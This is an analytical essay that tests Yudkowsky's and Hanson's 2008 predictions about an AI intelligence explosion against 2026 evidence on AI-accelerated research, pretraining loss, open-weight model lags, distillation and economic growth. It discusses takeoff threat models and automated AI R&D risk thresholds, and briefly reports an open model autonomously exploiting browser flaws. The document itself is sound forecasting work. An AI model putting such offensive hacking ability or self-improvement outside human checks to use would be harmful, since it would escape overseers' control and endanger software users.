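The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. An agent can score well on a test and still produce poor successors, so this measure is closer to *k* than an ordinary test score is.

All these agents resemble Engelbart's team more than Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, because they build better tools without changing the mind that uses them. Unlike Engelbart's mouse, though, these agents can suggest the next tool to build.

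### Programmers with and without AI

If AI speeds up AI research, it should first speed up programming. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to a February update (METR 2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

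METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, but only 4% less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals ran from a large reduction in time to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

The larger trial probably missed the biggest gains. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, and concluded the true speed-up was probably higher than its estimate.

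These trials provide good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but little evidence about a takeoff. Even the 18% time saving makes a programmer only about 1.2 times as fast, not far from the 10% advantage that Yudkowsky once guessed computers gave their users. That saving is also for ordinary software work, while an AI company needs ideas and experiments as well as code.

### From code to research

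Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much larger figures. It reported that the amount of code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times that in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed what this might mean for research, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his analysis.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helped only with that half. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then

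output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code therefore multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work badly, researchers would have produced eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast, leaving them a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work well, they would have moved more time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold increase.

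Research also needs computing power. Kwa used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. The table shows the results of both formulas for Anthropic's code figures, with computing power held constant.

| Period | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
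| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Code per contributor more than tripled between the table's first and last rows, but the pace of research rose by less than 40%. The feedback loop weakens at each step from code to research.

Even these gains may be overestimated, because AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers' code was about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. With that correction, Kwa's more cautious model gives an increase in output per researcher by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1, which implies that research is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. AI also writes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. But Kwa's assumption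 that AI helps only with code is probably too pessimistic.

The median respondent in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for details on how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The developers METR studied had been wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, so the fourfold figure deserves little weight.

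Anthropic itself was more cautious, writing in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress and that it helped mainly with engineering work and less with research judgment. This assessment fits the table better than the survey does. The distinction between engineering and research judgment also matters for Yudkowsky's theory, because his milestone was an AI that can do AI theory, and AI can become far more helpful with engineering without reaching that milestone.

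### Faster progress at Anthropic

By August 2026, AI was closer to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compared the public and private versions of the company's risk report from that month. Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two in the public version. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

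METR also sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

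METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, progress without AI's help would run at 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.8 in the last row of the table, which came from code instead of benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

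A rival explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, but later. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before they answer. On a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later and has kept roughly the same pace since.

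METR partly agreed, since it also thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos model arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In that version, less of the gain comes from a lasting change of pace. METR had evidence that neither critic could see, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

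A doubling is also far from a hard takeoff. At twice the old pace, a company needs ten years to make twenty years' progress. Making that progress in a week, as in Yudkowsky's faster scenarios, would require about a thousand times the old pace.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind's internal measure of capability had kept rising steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

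The 88% figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without much effect on the pace. If the other 12% of changes took no human time and the 88% took as much as before, engineers would finish the same work only 1.14 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, because reviewing a change usually takes less time than writing it, but human reviewers remain a bottleneck.

A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI now helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

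Kavukcuoglu's remark may not contradict the October report. He was partly explaining why Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be a major cause of the gains while the overall pace stays the same, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Google DeepMind's October figures are closer to Kurzweil's view of Moore's law than to Yudkowsky's. In Kurzweil's view, smarter minds only keep progress at its usual rate.

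### Longer tasks

Each company measures its progress differently, so METR's tests of many companies' models are a useful check. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

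METR's first study, in 2025, found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That doubling time has halved about once in seven years, whereas in Yudkowsky's model of engineers who run on the chips they design, every doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The timing of the acceleration also points to a cause other than AI research by AI. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared, which was also when reinforcement training and computing power per answer increased. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Progress seems to have sped up where people had changed the training, whereas a broad improvement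 in AI's ability to improve itself should have sped up progress more widely.

### The record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show the sharpest acceleration. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual score, called log-perplexity or loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens tested. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

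*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains this record for OpenAI's models. The table's figures are taken from quotations in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the single probability that would produce it if the model assigned that probability to every correct token.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
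|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

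The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But GPT-4, released within about a year of GPT-3.5, had a loss 0.08 lower. The 2026 rate is at most about twice as fast as that. The graph therefore shows a recovery from a long stall at least as much as a new speed.

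Part of the stall may be measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, and later models will look worse than they are unless OpenAI corrected for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the graph's shape was an artifact, and OpenAI admitted that its test sample was small. A post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase expressed doubt that measurement error explained the whole pattern, which seems reasonable for a change this large.

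gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gave a more ordinary explanation for the fall in 2026. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. This is an overhang in Yudkowsky's sense, but people released it.

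The dates support gw for the first part of the fall. A large training run takes months, so most of the research behind the March model must have come before coding agents became strong in early 2026. AI is a more plausible cause of the improvements later in the year. Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

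The improvements may also come more from better data than from redesigning a mind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the typical methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than a leading company's, but if the same is true of large models, an AI that speeds up pretraining may do so mainly by selecting and producing better content, which Hanson emphasized as a source of progress.

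Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of loss and stressed that loss does not account for reinforcement training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely changed. In 2026, loss broke its trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively explains the mismatch by differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

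Revenue growth is another competing explanation for rapid progress. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power to make still better models. This is a feedback loop, but it depends on customers and chip factories, much as Hanson expected growth to.

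Pachocki thought it conceivable that as soon as 2027, pretraining would see a rapid series of advances like the one AI had produced in mathematics. If AI found those advances, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be much stronger than any seen in the 2026 data.

### Past the level of a very smart human

In 2008, Yudkowsky ruled out the possibility that programmers could smoothly push an AI past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. AI has now passed that level in mathematics. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The same week, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

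These results can count against Yudkowsky. People produced the models mainly through larger training runs, better data and reinforcement learning, with little self-modification by the AI. Yudkowsky thought that running many fast copies of a von Neumann-level AI should set off an intelligence explosion, if one is possible. Companies can now do something close to this, with models that solve problems the best mathematicians had failed to solve. AI also helps to design its successors, but the best estimate of the resulting speedup at Anthropic is about a factor of two.

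Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that mathematics is the wrong test. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practice on millions of problems and learn from every mistake. AI theory has no such checker, so a researcher has to decide which question is worth an expensive experiment and whether a result on a small model will hold for a large one. Anthropic's April remark about research judgment and human involvement in 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes suggest that AI had not yet taken over this work. On this reading, the threshold is only now coming within reach, and Yudkowsky expected slow progress below it.

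The short time elapsed also supports the defense. The models that produced these proofs are at most months old, and training a successor takes months, so the self-improvement loop has had time to run perhaps once or twice at this level of ability.

Yudkowsky guessed that AI would master AI theory at roughly human level, and that strong self-improvement would probably start earlier. Models that surpass mathematicians while people still guide their research don't fit that guess. They fit better with Hanson's doubt that a single measure of "smarts" can describe what different AIs can do.

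On balance, the record is modest evidence against the 2008 version of Yudkowsky's prediction and weaker evidence against his looser 2021 version. His phrase "flatline or FOOM" also describes the present badly, since AI seems to make research at one leading company 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, which is neither. But he meant the phrase for an AI that improves itself, and in every laboratory that has published figures, AI still needs people to complete each round of improvement.

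## Whether AI gains have stayed with one developer or spread

Outsiders can't easily check how fast research moves inside a laboratory, but they can test released models and see how long competitors take to match them. Yudkowsky expected gains to stay with the AI that made them, while Hanson expected information to leak and common standards to help rivals use it. In late 2026, several companies have models of nearly equal ability, and anyone with enough hardware can run downloadable models that are some months behind. This favors Hanson so far, but much of the spread happened in a way neither man described, and some of it would stop if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models.

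### Shared designs and copied weights

Yudkowsky based his argument against trade on the AI field of 2008, where almost every ambitious project had its own design. In his e-book with Hanson, he wrote that if this was still true during a takeoff, an AI's improvements to itself would "definitely stay put". He acknowledged that a drastic change in the field could overturn this conclusion.

Almost all leading language models now use some form of the transformer. The similarity is easiest to see in *open-weight* models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten such designs from January and February 2026. Their developers included the American start-up Arcee AI, Ant Group in China and Cohere in Canada, yet several components recur. One is *mixture of experts*, which divides part of a network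 into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token, so a very large model takes less computation to run.

A company can adopt such a component after reading about it, and human engineers fit it to the company's own design. Yudkowsky's doubt about trade in code between AIs therefore remains untested, but AI projects no longer have the incompatible designs he described. Engineers need weeks or months to test a method and train a new model, so published methods would spread too slowly to matter in a week-long takeoff.

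Sharing open-weight models is closer to the trade in content that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about. Anyone can now download an open-weight model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer of a medical assistant, for instance, can start with a model that already reads, reasons and writes code.

Yudkowsky's problem of translating one AI's idea of an apple for a differently built AI does not arise here, because the buyer gets the architecture and the content together. Hanson's market in separable pieces of content has mostly failed to appear, because nobody can extract the knowledge of chemistry from one company's model and insert it into another's. Developers share whole models instead. The fine-tuned copies resemble the families of similar AIs for which Yudkowsky made an exception, but he did not foresee companies giving whole models away.

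### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also move skills between models with different designs. In *distillation*, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer uses the results to train a "student" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice.

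One of these papers shows how little material a developer may need. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They put together 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organize such teams.

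Yudkowsky could fairly deny that this is trade in cognitive content. The student learns from examples, which he had always accepted that AI programmers could obtain, and never receives the teacher's internal concepts. But a worked solution from o1 contains reasoning steps that OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to teach its model to produce, and the student does not have to rediscover them.

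Yudkowsky was partly right about the barriers to sharing between AI systems, because differently built models still cannot directly exchange what they know. But he was wrong that these barriers would keep gains with one developer, at least for AI at its present level, since skills that one company paid to develop appear in its competitors' models.

According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model's developer still needs advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

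### How large the leads are

The leading closed developers, which sell access to their models but keep the weights private, are close in capability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, up from 157 for the Gemini model of early September (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic took the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

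Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, which corresponded to four months. At that rate, two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind the leaders in October, and Fable 5.2 was about ten weeks ahead of the previous best model when it came out. This conversion is rough because scores jump when companies release new models.

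Researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in several ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. He took the best open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. A Claude model had reached that level 93 days earlier.

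Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that counts only tests of hacking and related skills. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and separates the benchmarks with secret questions from those with public ones.

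| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The same index, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| British government cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
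| Nine public benchmarks | Various | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Various | 8–10 months |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A more serious problem, suggested by the longer lag on private benchmarks, is that developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling public tests.

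Other comparisons also give conflicting results about how good the open-weight models are. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quoted another Artificial Analysis index on which Kimi scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. But Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch AI gave models realistic tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. The true lag in useful ability is probably longer than three months, though these figures provide no evidence that it is years.

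The short lags of 2026 are much stronger evidence against a slow local takeoff than against a fast one, because a lead matters only relative to the length of the takeoff. Even the ten weeks between Fable 5.2 and the previous best model would be enough for the leader to finish a one-week takeoff alone.

The gap in ability between two companies can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. If AI doubles the speed of research everywhere, a company that stays three months behind is missing as much progress as used to take six months.

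### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Hanson listed leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. In September 2026, three American security agencies alleged a very large one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions and collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

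Such a leak could happen quickly. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If the allegation is true, skills passed from a leading American model to a Chinese competitor in less than eight weeks.

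The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. That was about seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Everyone in this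 dispute has an interest in the answer, and Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls when it made its claim.

The scores are compatible with both accounts. The agencies say Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and its GLM-5.3 scores just below GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, as one might expect of a model distilled from it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scores above Fable 5, the most recent model Moonshot is alleged to have distilled. Moonshot must have made improvements of its own or learned from a newer model.

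The leading company did not gain a lasting lead, either because the Chinese companies copied its improvements or because they were able to find the improvements themselves. Which explanation is right matters more for the future, because a company that depends on learning from another company's model will fall behind if it loses access to that model.

The American government wants to make that happen. The three agencies advised AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. In November the government also announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Hanson's 2008 list of things that widen the gap between competitors included laws against sharing, so a local takeoff could become more likely for political reasons unrelated to incompatible minds.

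### Unreleased models and computing power

All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. For example, outsiders cannot test the internal OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

The known delays before wider release have been short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, about two months later. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before publishing its weights. Measured by the date of first sale, the model was only 52 days behind, so the usual figures overstate Moonshot's lag. They also leave out the private progress of its American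 competitors.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best recent example of one developer suddenly moving ahead. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview and scored 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept a seven-month lead, it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

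By November, some dangerous hacking skills were available to anyone. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws behind them. It broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

Gains would spread more slowly if developers waited longer to release their models. If a company used its best model only for its own research, competitors could not learn from the model's answers or try to match its scores. They would still learn some of the company's methods through published papers, departing employees and independent discovery. Companies are under commercial pressure to release their models, because they need revenue to pay for the next ones. A government that took over a laboratory would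 not face that pressure, as Shulman argued against Hanson in 2008.

Computing power is much harder to copy than a method. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If two companies know the same methods, the one with seven times the computing power can run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers. If research cannot speed up without more computing power, access to it may determine who benefits from a takeoff.

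So far, the difference in computing power has produced a lag of months. The American share is divided among competing companies, and the figures do not show that any one of them holds most of it. Their suppliers also gain. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next. This fits Hanson's expectation that a winner's suppliers would share in its success.

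Yudkowsky expected gains to stay with one developer because improvements would be hard to transfer, whereas Hanson listed unequal resources among the things that widen gaps. If concentrated hardware led to a single winner, that would therefore not fully vindicate Yudkowsky.

Closed developers may have another advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models continuously on user feedback. A company with more users would then improve its models faster and attract still more users. This feedback loop would be local to one company, but it would run only as fast as customers gave feedback.

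### General models and specialized products

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI able to replace a human researcher could also learn other jobs has held up well, since the leading systems of 2026 are general. Epoch AI gave the same six models eleven tasks, ranging from graphic design to research on data centers, to test whether AI could do its staff's work. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but neither reliably met Epoch's standards. The models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work, such as designing an informative experiment. They were weak at a kind of thinking that many professions need, rather than skilled in one profession and unable to learn another.

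The same change has happened in games. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, wins 98% of its attempts at the strategy game Slay the Spire on the basic difficulty. It wins 35% on the hardest difficulty of a 2026 sequel, which it has much less information about. The best human players win about 95% at that difficulty.

Specialized systems are still used for narrow, clearly defined problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is specialized, as Deep Blue was, and Yudkowsky never denied that such programs could succeed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as they acknowledge using specialized AI tools like AlphaFold. They use language models to read papers, write and program, so general models do much of the work that accompanies the use of specialized tools.

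Hanson's market of varied AIs has appeared in a different form, mostly as specialized products built on a few general models. Many companies sell products for one kind of customer, such as programmers or lawyers, by giving a general model suitable instructions, tools and data. Interconnects also expects businesses to use more open-weight models for repetitive work, and investors to fund small, efficient models designed for particular fields.

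Making those models is much more concentrated than using them. Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, with many open-weight developers in "perpetual catch-up". Four is far from Yudkowsky's single winner, but also fewer than the large community of developers Hanson imagined.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that general minds would beat a collection of narrow ones. Hanson can accept this without giving up much of his position, since the extreme specialization was Yudkowsky's guess at Hanson's view. But the success of general minds doesn't imply that gains will stay with one developer. A mind that can do every job removes one reason for AIs to trade with each other, but it does not stop another company from building a similar mind a few weeks later.

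### Growth in the wider economy

Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles every week to month, and nothing like that has happened yet. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate at which it doubles in a little over twenty years.

American economic growth rose to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. At that rate, the economy would double in about sixteen and a half years. If it grew a hundred times as fast, it would double every two months, and if it grew a thousand times as fast, every six days.

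The 4.3% figure is also weak evidence of what AI can produce. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment in the AI build-out. Spending on data centers raises measured output during construction, whether or not the AI they run later makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is a better measure of whether people have become more productive. In American businesses outside farming, it was 2.1% higher than a year before, an increase the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

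Fortune reported in December 2026 that only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Slow adoption fits Hanson's view, since he had expected it for brain emulations too.

Ordinary economic growth is not yet evidence for either man's view, because both expected it before a takeoff. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the decisive change happens inside one project, and the economy may look normal until the AI acts on the outside world. In Hanson's scenario, the first rise in growth would be much smaller than the usual variation from quarter to quarter.

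A rapidly growing industry can remain hard to see for years. Suppose an AI sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows 2.5-fold a year. In the first year it adds only 0.15 percentage points to growth. After five years it is nearly a tenth of the size of the original economy, and two and a half years later it is about as large as the whole original economy. Shortages of chips, power or customers might stop it long before then. For several years, though, total output would look much the same whether the sector was about to transform the economy or level off.
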